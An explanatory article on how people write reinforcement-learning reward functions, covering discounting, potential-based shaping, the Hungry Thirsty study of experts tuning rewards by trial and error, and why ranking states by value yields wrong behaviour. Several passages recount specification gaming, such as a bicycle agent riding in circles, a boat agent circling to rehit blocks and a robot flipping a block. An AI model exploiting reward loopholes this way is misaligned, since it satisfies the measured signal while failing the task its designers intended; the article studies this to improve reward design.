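# How human experts write reward functions, and how those functions fail

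## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to get one wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the right moves. A person writes a reward function, a rule that gives the program a number at each step, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the sum of those numbers. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists Go, chess, poker, the cooling of data centres and the fine-tuning of language models among the method's successes.

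A person writes a reward function to tell the program what it should achieve. Research papers often assume that a good one is available. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice engineers write it themselves, that the work is difficult, and that they have no easy way to check the result.

### Reward and return

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard or the joint angles of a robot arm. It takes an action, moves to a new state, and receives a reward, which is the number the reward function assigns to that step. A trajectory is one run of the agent, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy.

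The agent does not try to maximise any single reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards along the whole trajectory:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0 only the next one counts. Outcomes often depend on chance, so an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

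Textbooks cover this, but in the main study of the subject, which Knox summarises, most of the 30 trained participants set their rewards by ranking states from best to worst.

The discount factor, γ, can change which policy is optimal even when every reward stays the same. In an example from Knox, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops, each two steps long. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. The discounted reward from one loop is 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the left loop is optimal when γ is below 0.5 and the right loop is optimal when γ is above 0.5.

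The discount factors people use in practice can also make an agent more short-sighted than one might expect. Driving simulations often advance in steps of a tenth of a second. With that step length and γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth as much as an immediate one, and a reward 46 seconds ahead counts for a hundredth. At γ = 0.9, a reward about two seconds ahead counts for a tenth.

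Most projects have two discount factors, and Knox warns against confusing them. One is part of the task definition and helps determine which policy is best. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm. Engineers often set it lower to make learning more stable, but the agent then optimizes a somewhat different sum of rewards.

### One small grid

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is in the top right corner. Each action moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal. The designer wants the agent to arrive as soon as possible, and the shortest route takes four steps. For now, there is no discounting.

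One reward function for this task gives -1 for every step until the goal. The return is then minus the travel time, so the shortest route returns -4, and a route with one step backwards and one to make up for it returns -6. Maximising the return is the same as minimising the travel time, so this function describes the task exactly. Knox recommends aiming for returns that have a plain meaning like this. Similarly, if a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning.

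Now suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by giving +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return now counts steps towards the goal, and nothing limits how many of those the agent can take. It can step forward for 1, step back for 0, and repeat this forever, whereas reaching the goal would stop it from collecting any more reward.

| Reward function | Direct route, 4 steps | 6 steps, one of them backwards | 100 steps back and forth, never arriving |
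|---|---|---|---|
| -1 per step | -4 | -6 | -100 |
| +1 per step towards the goal, otherwise 0 | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| 0 per step towards the goal, otherwise -1 | 0 | -1 | -50 |
| +1 on arrival, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Discounting fixes the +1 function only if it is heavy. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect 1, or it can pace back and forth forever and collect γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 - γ²). Pacing is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62, and almost 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

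The third row of the table subtracts 1 from every reward in the second, which changes the optimal policy from pacing endlessly to taking the shortest route. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy. Knox notes that adding the same number to all of them is harmless only if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. In a task that ends on success or failure, they usually don't, so the added constant rewards or penalizes the agent for each extra step.

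Knox still counts the third function as a mistake, although it produces the right behaviour here. Its return measures wrong moves rather than time. If someone moves the goal, or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead to it (a wall might make the apparent detour the faster way), the function will penalize the agent for taking the fastest route. The designer can write the -1 function without knowing the route.

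### Why designers leave sparse rewards

The last row of the table is a sparse reward, which is given only for success. Without discounting, it does not favor speed, since the return is 1 whether success takes four steps or four thousand. With a discount factor of 0.9, faster success is worth more, about 0.73 for the direct route and about 0.59 for the six-step route.

Sparse rewards are easy to write and understand, but Muslimani and colleagues explain that designers use them less in practice because current algorithms struggle to learn from such infrequent signals. An agent moving at random will soon reach the goal on a three-by-three grid, but on a thousand-by-thousand grid it may receive only zeros for a very long time, which gives it no reason to prefer one policy to another. When a reward does arrive, the algorithm has to work out which of many thousands of moves earned it, a difficulty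 known as the credit assignment problem. Agents built on language models still face this problem. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as extremely challenging for agents that navigate websites under sparse rewards.

So designers turn to dense rewards, which also reward or penalize steps along the way. The -1 function is technically dense, but it gives little guidance to an agent that has just started learning, because good and bad steps get the same penalty. Designers usually want to give the agent a hint about which steps are good. Adding rewards to help the agent learn, beyond those that measure success, is called shaping.

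A shaped reward function uses one number for two purposes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes them as defining the task and leaving "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. The agent can't distinguish between the two kinds of reward. It maximises the total, so if the bread crumbs add up to more than the reward for completing the task, it will collect them instead of completing the task.

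This has happened in real projects, and the pacing agent on the grid is a simplified version of one of them. In a 1998 passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the course quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy was then to circle and hit the same blocks over and over.

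In both cases, the agent can collect a bonus more than once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory has the highest total reward, for instance by making a detour through the milestone worth the time.

### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy alone

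There is a form of shaping that avoids the problem altogether. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed that the designer first assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, typically higher for states nearer to success. The reward for a step from state s to state s' then becomes

r' = r + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back to a lower one. The bicycle's reward function left out the penalty for moving back.

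The proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged is short. Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards contribute to the return

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term in the middle. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) - Φ(s₀) is left. In an endless task, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer makes it zero by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. That leaves -Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every trajectory from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best one is still the best. Muslimani and colleagues extend the result from the optimal policy to the whole ranking. In endless tasks, the order of all trajectories, and of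 all gambles between them, stays the same as long as they share the same distribution of starting states.

On the grid, we can set the potential of each cell to minus its distance from the goal, keeping γ = 1 and the basic reward of -1 per step. A step toward the goal now earns -1 + 1 = 0 and a step away earns -1 - 1 = -2, so the agent gets useful information from every move. Pacing back and forth gains nothing from the shaping, because the +1 and the -1 cancel. The shaping adds 4 in total to any route that reaches the goal. The direct route therefore returns 0 and the six-step route returns -2, so the gap between them is still 2.

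Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing further about how the environment works, no other kind of added reward can guarantee an unchanged optimal policy. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to these other kinds of reward. Such rewards may still be harmless in a particular environment, but someone has to check that they are.

The guarantee covers which behavior is optimal, not how quickly, or whether, the agent learns it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes one problem. Suppose the grid also has a pit, which ends the run with a heavy penalty. The pit is a terminal state, so its potential has to be zero, and an agent that falls in from a cell three steps from the goal collects a shaping bonus of 3. The penalty still makes the pit a bad choice overall, but the bonus makes that harder to learn. As Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified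 Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, whereas many modern systems revise their hints during training.

Good potentials are also hard to find. The ideal potential for each state is the best return obtainable from it. The grid example uses this potential, but a designer who knew it for a real task would hardly need reinforcement learning. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* acknowledges this difficulty and, like many practical methods, gives up the guarantee to speed up learning.

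### What belongs in the reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, advise designers to use the reward to state what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Knox gives the same advice and adds that Sutton and Barto would put hints about good behaviour in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Potential-based shaping is nearly equivalent to setting those initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial estimates already include the potential.

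The advice assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This is true only under certain conditions. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the present step and not on the history. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position. A failure is therefore not always the writer's fault. Bowling and others later showed that the hypothesis holds exactly when the designer's preferences obey the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how preferences carry over time, a result restated in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026).

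### Ways of getting it wrong

When an agent trained on a hand-written reward function misbehaves, the cause may be that the function describes a different task from the one the designer intended. The +1 function on the grid has this problem. Krakovna and colleagues recount another example, in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. The learning worked, so a better algorithm would not have helped. A stronger algorithm can even make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

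A different problem occurs when the reward function is right but the agent fails to learn. With the sparse reward on the thousand-by-thousand grid and a discount factor below 1, the optimal policy is still the shortest route, but the agent may never find the goal. The remedy is a change to the algorithm, more exploration or careful shaping. A designer who rewrites the reward function instead may replace a correct statement of the task with a wrong one that is easier to learn.

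A reward function may also work only with one algorithm or one choice of settings. Suppose a designer trains an agent on the +1 function with the algorithm's discount factor set to 0.5. For an agent next to the goal, pacing is then worth about 0.67 and finishing is worth 1, so the agent walks straight there. If a colleague sets the discount factor to 0.9, the same function produces an agent that paces forever. Researchers call such a function overfitted, meaning that it does well in the learning context where its designer tuned it but worse than some alternative across others.

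These faults can produce the same behavior. An agent that wanders about the grid may be following its rewards perfectly or may have learned nothing, and an agent that reaches the goal may do so because of a lucky setting. In a small enough environment, researchers can tell the faults apart by calculating the optimal policy directly, without any learning, and checking whether it performs the intended task.

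## How do trained people go about writing a reward function?

In the main study of this question, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simple grid task and to think aloud as they worked. The environment was small enough for the researchers to compute optimal policies directly, so they could compare what people said with the behaviour their functions rewarded.

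The researchers recruited participants by email, through mailing lists and faculty at four US research universities. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning methods, used the methods in research, or passed a class that covered them in depth. The results therefore describe people with academic training better than they describe engineers who have spent years on deployed systems.

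Each session lasted an hour, and 19 of the 30 took place in person. Participants received $40, and the researchers promised another $10 to anyone whose submission produced one of the ten best agents. This gave participants a small incentive to make the agent perform well.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues adapted the task, Hungry Thirsty, from one that Singh, Lewis and Barto published in 2009. An agent spends 200 steps on a four-by-four grid. Food is in one random corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between cells. At each step the agent can eat, drink, or move up, down, left or right.

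Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty. Drinking works only at the water. It ends the agent's thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Eating prevents hunger for only one step, so the agent has to keep eating. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

A good agent stands at the food and eats until it becomes thirsty, then walks to the water, drinks, and walks back. A drink lasts ten steps on average, and the walk back uses some of them. If the food is three steps from the water, the agent arrives still able to eat about 73% of the time (0.9³). At nine steps, the longest distance on this grid, that falls to about 39% (0.9⁹). If the agent gets thirsty on the way, it has to go back and drink again. Muslimani and colleagues calculated that when food and water are in neighbouring corners, even the optimal policy averages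 only about 96 of 200 steps without hunger.

The first 12 participants had a harder version, a six-by-six grid on which the food and water could be 16 steps apart. The researchers saw them struggling and gave the other 18 the smaller grid. The study's figures on how people worked combine the two groups.

The reward function in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them as a list, always in the same order:

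| Place in the list | State | When the agent is in it | Does the step count towards the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hungry and thirsty | Mostly on the way to the water | No |
| 2 | Hungry only | At the water after a drink, or on the way to the food | No |
| 3 | Thirsty only | For one step, when thirst returns during a meal | Yes |
| 4 | Neither | Just after a meal | Yes |

The sparse reward function is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Its undiscounted return is the number of steps without hunger, which is exactly the goal.

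Few reward functions are simpler than this. Because every run lasts 200 steps, adding the same constant to all four numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, doesn't change the optimal policy. Only two degrees of freedom therefore affect what the agent should do.

### An hour with the notebook

Participants worked in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text and runnable code. They set each of four rewards between -1 and 1 in steps of 0.05, which allows about 2.8 million combinations, and a scaling factor could multiply all four. They also chose a learning algorithm (DDQN, PPO or A2C, all in common use) and its hyperparameters, settings such as the discount factor and the learning rate. The researchers randomised whether the notebook asked first for the rewards or for the algorithm, because they did not want the order to push people towards adjusting rewards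 by trial and error.

While an agent trained, the notebook plotted a measure of success, the number of hunger-free steps in each 200-step episode, along with the return under the participant's own reward function. It also drew a heat map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could watch a trained agent run through one episode and look up the settings and graphs of their earlier attempts. Designers of real systems often have less information, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that even defining a measure of success can be hard.

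In other ways, the setup made it hard to learn by trial and error. On the researchers' own machine, training for 5,000 episodes took about three minutes with DDQN, seven with PPO and eight and a half with A2C, so participants who let training finish could train only a limited number of agents in the time they had. The notebook also put the food and water in new random corners each time a participant trained a new agent. There are 12 possible placements, some much harder than others, and participants had to write a function that worked in all of them. If an agent did better after a participant changed the rewards, the cause might have been the new rewards or an easier placement, such as food closer to the water.

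Every participant had to train at least three agents, though the experimenter said they could train the same one three times. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination of rewards, algorithm and settings. They then answered five questions, including how closely the session resembled their past experience of training agents and whether they had shaped their reward function.

### Turning speech into themes

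An experimenter took detailed notes as participants talked, and occasionally prompted them with an open question such as "what are you trying to do now?" Booth and colleagues then applied thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in material like interviews and transcripts. The analyst gives every statement a short summary, or code, then condenses the codes into low-level themes and those into a few high-level themes. The 30 sessions produced 990 codes, about 33 per person, which became 212 low-level themes and then 10 high-level ones.

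There is no numerical test of whether a thematic analysis has succeeded. Researchers judge it by whether the themes are consistent and coherent and describe the statements well. Another team might have grouped the same statements differently, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between independent coders. Still, Booth and colleagues were more systematic than many researchers who say they use thematic analysis. They coded every statement and included the full analysis in the supplementary material. Dewitt (2025), in *Please explain your response*, a guide to analysing people's written explanations in surveys, complains that researchers often run unstructured analyses and mistakenly call them thematic analysis.

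### Six strategies

The analysis identified six strategies, based on folklore, intuition, trial and error, hypotheses, random choice and reason. They apply to the whole job, including choosing the algorithm and settings. Participants often switched between two or more of them.

Participant P25 repeated hearsay about the scaling factor, saying, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important." P27 gave a reason that someone could check, saying the factor "must be very large, I think, since you might only see little food." Both remarks concern how well the agent learns rather than what the task is, and scaling may well affect learning. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate could make training less likely to settle on a policy in time.

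P5 gave a better example of reasoning by considering the reward an agent accumulates over a sequence of states. After realising that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large, P5 explained that the agent would keep incurring it on the way back to the water.

P28's remarks are the paper's example of trial and error. P28 gave -1 to the worst state (hungry and thirsty), 1 to the best (neither) and -0.25 to hungry only. For thirsty only, P28 wanted something not too close to -1 and decided, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." P28 eventually submitted [-1, -0.05, -0.25, 1], keeping the values for the worst and best states but changing the middle.

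The paper does not label any quotation as an example of intuition, hypotheses or random choice, and its main text does not give the number of people who used each strategy. The strategies also seem to overlap. P28's "arbitrary small value" could count as a random choice, and the ranking that came before it could count as intuition. The list is useful for describing the range of things trained people do, but it would be a mistake to treat it as six types of designer.

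### Trying, watching and changing

Hardly any of the participants followed the conventional advice to state the goal in the reward function and change it only if it turns out to measure the wrong thing. Of the 30 participants, 28 (93%) tried at least two reward functions, and the average was 4.1 different functions each. Participants typically kept editing even after they had written one that described the task correctly, and many finished with a function that did worse under some algorithm than one they had already tried. In her later thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) makes the general point that experts write their specifications with respect to the learning algorithm.

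Shaping was nearly universal too, used by 29 of the 30. Booth and colleagues find this striking because every algorithm in the notebook could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], without shaping.

The participants had some reason to shape their rewards, since shaping lets many algorithms learn Hungry Thirsty faster, according to the paper. The bonus went to those whose agents had the best "cumulative performance". If that meant performance summed over all of training, as it does in the paper's computational experiments, faster learning would have improved their chances of winning it. But shaping did not guarantee better performance. When the researchers later tested 107 functions that participants had written during the sessions, the plain sparse one performed best with both PPO and A2C.

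Half the participants (the paper lists 16) named something they thought was wrong with a reward function at least once before changing it. They include P28, who is also the example of trial and error. These were perceived errors, though, and a participant could misdiagnose the problem, especially when the rewards, the algorithm, the settings and the position of the food might all have changed since the previous run.

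It is reasonable to wonder whether people work like this only when a researcher gives them an hour and an unfamiliar grid. Booth and colleagues also ran a separate survey of practitioners from two universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Of the 24 who completed it, 22 (92%) had used trial and error to refine their most recent one. Half had been working on robotics. They could give several answers to most of the questions:

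| Question about the latest reward function | Answers, out of 24 respondents |
|---|---|
| How did you write the first version? | Intuition about how the agent would learn: 15; someone else's reward function: 15; knowledge of how the agent should behave: 13; a performance objective for the task: 10; learning from demonstrations: 6; a goal region: 1 |
| How did you evaluate it? | Watching the trained agent: 18; plotting a performance metric: 15; watching the agent during training: 12; plotting the return: 6; scoring example trajectories: 2 |
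| Did the trained agent behave suboptimally? | Yes, it got stuck, so I changed the rewards: 13; yes, it got stuck, so I changed the algorithm or settings: 11; yes, it used a loophole, so I changed the rewards: 7; no: 4 |

Only 10 respondents started by stating what success would be, which is the textbook advice. Copying was more common, but the Hungry Thirsty study could not observe it because its participants wrote their own numbers. Only two people scored example trajectories, although a designer can do that with pencil and paper before training anything. When an agent stopped improving, 13 people changed the rewards, and fewer changed the algorithm. Some of the 13 may have been rewriting a correct description of the task.

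The survey is small and self-reported, and it asked about trial and error as a yes-or-no question, so a yes could mean anything from one correction to months of adjustments. Other evidence also suggests that practitioners find writing rewards hard. In a survey of 65 practitioners, *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (2023) found that 86% had run into problems with the reward, compared with 83% for the environment and 80% for hyperparameters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual cycle as proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward. It also notes that the field jokingly calls this "graduate student descent", after the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

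One reason for the trial and error may be that people can't easily predict behaviour from the numbers in a reward function. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, many of them from Booth and colleagues' published data. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

How many versions people try probably depends on how much time and effort each attempt takes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, tuned a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. The function had eight weights, for things like distance from the pad, fuel use and crashing. After each change, participants immediately saw what return the new weights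 gave to a set of recorded landings, without training an agent, and could compare these returns with an expert's preferences. They made between 5 and 89 adjustments each. The average was 50 for the five who saw only the returns and 44 for the six who also saw a score for agreement with the expert. These averages are roughly ten times the number of functions people tried in Hungry Thirsty, although the tasks differ and even a small change to one weight counts as an adjustment.

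These participants wrote different reward functions. Ten of the 11 chose dense rewards. Their weights for the change in distance to the pad ranged from -2,000 to 3. A negative weight rewards approaching the pad, so at least one participant penalized approaching it.

### Ranking the states

According to Booth and colleagues, the most important habit is weighing how good each state is. Of the 30 participants, 83% made remarks to this effect. One participant, P25, started with the best state, neither hungry nor thirsty, and gave it 1. The worst state, both hungry and thirsty, got -1. P25 judged being free of thirst better than being free of hunger, so hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and thirsty but not hungry got -0.35.

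The goal distinguishes only between hungry and not hungry, so the state in which the agent is thirsty but not hungry is a complete success. P25's numbers match the ranking, which sounds sensible, but P25 penalised that state and rewarded one in which the agent is hungry. The optimal policy for P25's function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state. One of them, P23, argued that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect it at the water and never look for food. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least four people must have ranked the states at one point and thought about accumulated reward at another.

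### What thinking aloud can reveal

Someone who saw only the submitted functions could tell that P25's numbers were wrong, but not whether they came from a slip, a misreading of the rules or random search. The remarks rule out some of these explanations, and because participants made them while choosing the numbers, they had less opportunity to invent a rationale afterwards. The functions also support what participants said. The paper's appendix picks out several, including [-1, -0.7, -0.5, 1], [-1, -0.4, 0.3, 1] and [-10, -6.5, 5.5, 10], and these three have the shape one would expect from a person who fixes the worst and best states first and then fits the others in between.

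What people leave unsaid is harder to interpret. An experienced designer might take accumulation into account without mentioning it, so 30% is best read as a minimum. Talking can also change how people work. Someone who has to keep speaking may favor ideas that are easy to put into words, and "this state is better than that one" is much easier to say than an estimate of a discounted sum over 200 steps. Even a neutral question about what a participant is trying to do may prompt them to come up with a plan they didn't have.

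Booth and colleagues conclude that people wrote functions that misdescribed the task mainly because they did not pay attention to accumulated reward. This is plausible, and P25's error can be traced from the remark to the numbers to the agent at the water. But the study did not assign some people to rank states and others to add up rewards, and the paper does not report whether the 30% who mentioned accumulation wrote correct functions more often than the rest.

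P23's function is a reason for caution here. P23 submitted [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], in which the second number is a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. P23 had warned against rewarding that state. When the food and water are in opposite corners, the optimal policy for this function keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty, as P23 had predicted. The paper doesn't report when in the session P23 gave the warning, so it may have come after P23 had settled on those numbers, or P23 may have gone back to an earlier version that seemed to train well.

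## Why does ranking situations from best to worst produce the wrong behaviour?

In Hungry Thirsty, participant P25 assigned a reward of -1.0 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, -0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1.0 to being neither. These rewards follow P25's ranking of the states, but the optimal policy for them is to stay at the water and drink. Booth and colleagues call it myopic to rank states from best to worst without working out how the rewards add up over time.

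### Adding up P25's rewards

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent that has just had a drink can keep drinking or set off for the food.

The calculation assumes that thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, except that a step spent drinking always leaves the agent not thirsty. It also assumes that an agent that gets thirsty on the way to the food turns back at once, while one that reaches the food first eats until thirst returns and then walks back. Rewards are not discounted. The figures are long-run averages per step, so they exclude the effects of how a 200-step run begins and ends.

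An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty at every step, so it earns 0.3 per step.

Trips for food earn much less than staying at the water. The agent reaches the food without getting thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). In the other 61% of cases, it gains 0.3 per step on the way out and loses 1 per step on the way back, for a net loss of about 4 by the time it drinks again, about ten steps after it left. On a successful trip, it gains 3 on the way out and an average of 9 from eating, then loses 0.35 when thirst returns and 9 on the walk back. The total is 2.65 over about 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, so the agent would do better by staying at the water even if every trip succeeded.

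| State | Share of time, staying at the water | Share of time, making trips for food | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0% | 39.3% | -1 |
| Hungry only | 100% | 38.0% | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 0% | 2.3% | -0.35 |
| Neither | 0% | 20.4% | 1 |
| **Average reward per step** | **0.30** | **-0.08** | |

The result doesn't depend on the assumption about drinking. If thirst could return even on a step spent drinking, staying would earn 0.17 per step, still far more than the trips earn. The same method reproduces what Booth and colleagues found by computer for P23's function, [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. The function fails at nine steps, where staying earns 0.5 and trips earn 0.39, but works at three steps, where trips earn 0.62.

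Distance matters for P25 too. With the food three steps away, trips earn about 0.32 per step, slightly more than staying. Booth and colleagues report that the agent drinks forever, but they don't say which placement they mean. By this calculation, their report is clearly right when the food is far away, but staying and making trips earn almost the same when it is near.

### The same ranking with other gaps

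It is tempting to blame P25's order, which puts "hungry only" above "thirsty only" although only the second counts as a success. But correcting the order doesn't help, and keeping P25's order can work perfectly well:

| Reward function, food nine steps away | Staying | Trips | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25's own: [-1, 0.3, -0.35, 1] | 0.30 | -0.08 | Staying |
| Middle two states swapped: [-1, 0.3, 0.35, 1] | 0.30 | -0.07 | Staying |
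| P25's order, other gaps: [-0.03, -0.01, -0.02, 1] | -0.01 | 0.19 | Trips |
| P25's order, same best and worst: [-1, -0.5, -0.7, 1] | -0.50 | -0.40 | Trips |

Swapping the middle two states makes almost no difference because the agent is "thirsty only" 2.3% of the time. Even if P25 had set the reward for that state to 1, the agent would still have stayed at the water. It stays there because P25 gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the agent can remain in that state indefinitely. With P25's other three numbers unchanged, that reward would have to fall below about -0.32 before trips for food became worthwhile.

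A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the share of time the policy spends in that state. A ranking gives no information about these shares, which depend on the distance to the food and on how often thirst returns. It also doesn't fix the sizes of the rewards. Even after setting the worst state to -1 and the best to 1, the designer still has to choose the two rewards in between, and P25's ranking determines only which of those is larger.

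*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. Changing the gaps between rewards can change the optimal policies even when the order stays the same, as the table shows.

A reward function can also work well when its ranking of situations looks wrong. Booth and colleagues mention that Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for the best reward function for a continuing version of Hungry Thirsty and found [-0.05, -0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It gives the agent twice as much reward for being thirsty but fed as for being neither hungry nor thirsty, an order hardly anyone would choose by asking which state is best.

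### Reward and value

P25's ranking is a sensible ordering of states by value, but the reward for a state should reflect only what being there is worth in itself. The value of a state is the expected return from there onwards, so it also includes what the state leads to. In Hungry Thirsty, quenching thirst earns nothing towards the goal, but it has a high value because the agent can't eat while thirsty.

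The table gives these values under the goal's own reward function, [0, 0, 1, 1], for an agent standing at the food, nine steps from the water. Each value is how many more hunger-free steps the agent can expect in the long run than an agent at the water that has just drunk.

| State of an agent at the food | Reward under the goal | Value | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | -2.3 | -1 |
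| Hungry only | 0 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | -1.3 | -0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |

An agent that is thirsty but not hungry has gained one hunger-free step, but it then needs a long walk to the water before it can eat again. An agent that is hungry but not thirsty can start eating at once, so it is in the better situation if "better" means having better prospects. P25's ranking exactly matches the order of the values.

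A reinforcement learning algorithm already accounts for a state's prospects by adding up the rewards that the state leads to. If the designer also rewards the state for its prospects, the agent collects that extra reward at every step it spends there, whether or not it ever gets the later rewards. At the water, P25's agent earns 0.3 per step for being in a good position to go and eat, even if it never goes.

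This doesn't prove that P25 was thinking about prospects, because people can mean several things when they say, as P25 did, that some states are better than others. Knox asks in his lecture whether the word "reward" is part of the problem. In ordinary speech a reward is something you get for being good, which can lead designers to score each state by how good it is. Control engineers, who work with costs instead, may find it more natural to think about the total.

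### How little confusion it takes

One might hope that mixing some value into the reward would do only limited harm, since a state that people value is usually a step in the right direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this hope can fail badly. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal value V\* if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

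c r̂ + k = (1 - β) r + β V\*

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the reward function is pure value. At β = 0, which the definition excludes, it would be correct up to scale and a constant.

P25's function nearly fits this formula. Blending three parts of the goal's reward with one part of the values in the table above (β = 0.25), then rescaling so that the worst state gets -1 and the best gets 1, gives [-1, 0.32, -0.32, 1]. The comparison is loose because it uses the values at a single location, whereas the definition covers every state, and because β could be chosen to fit.

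Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is -1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward, M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

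Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The worst an agent can do is reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns -1 per step.

Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 to encourage progress, which is small compared with the existing reward of 100. An agent that stays there collects 5 at every step, while one that keeps moving collects 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The optimal policy for the new function is therefore to stay, which is the worst policy for the real task. Any reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal has the same effect.

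Very little conflation is needed because the instrumental goal is one step from the jackpot. Its value is about 97 higher than the common state's, compared with 99 for the terminal goal. With these numbers, β only has to exceed about 0.02.

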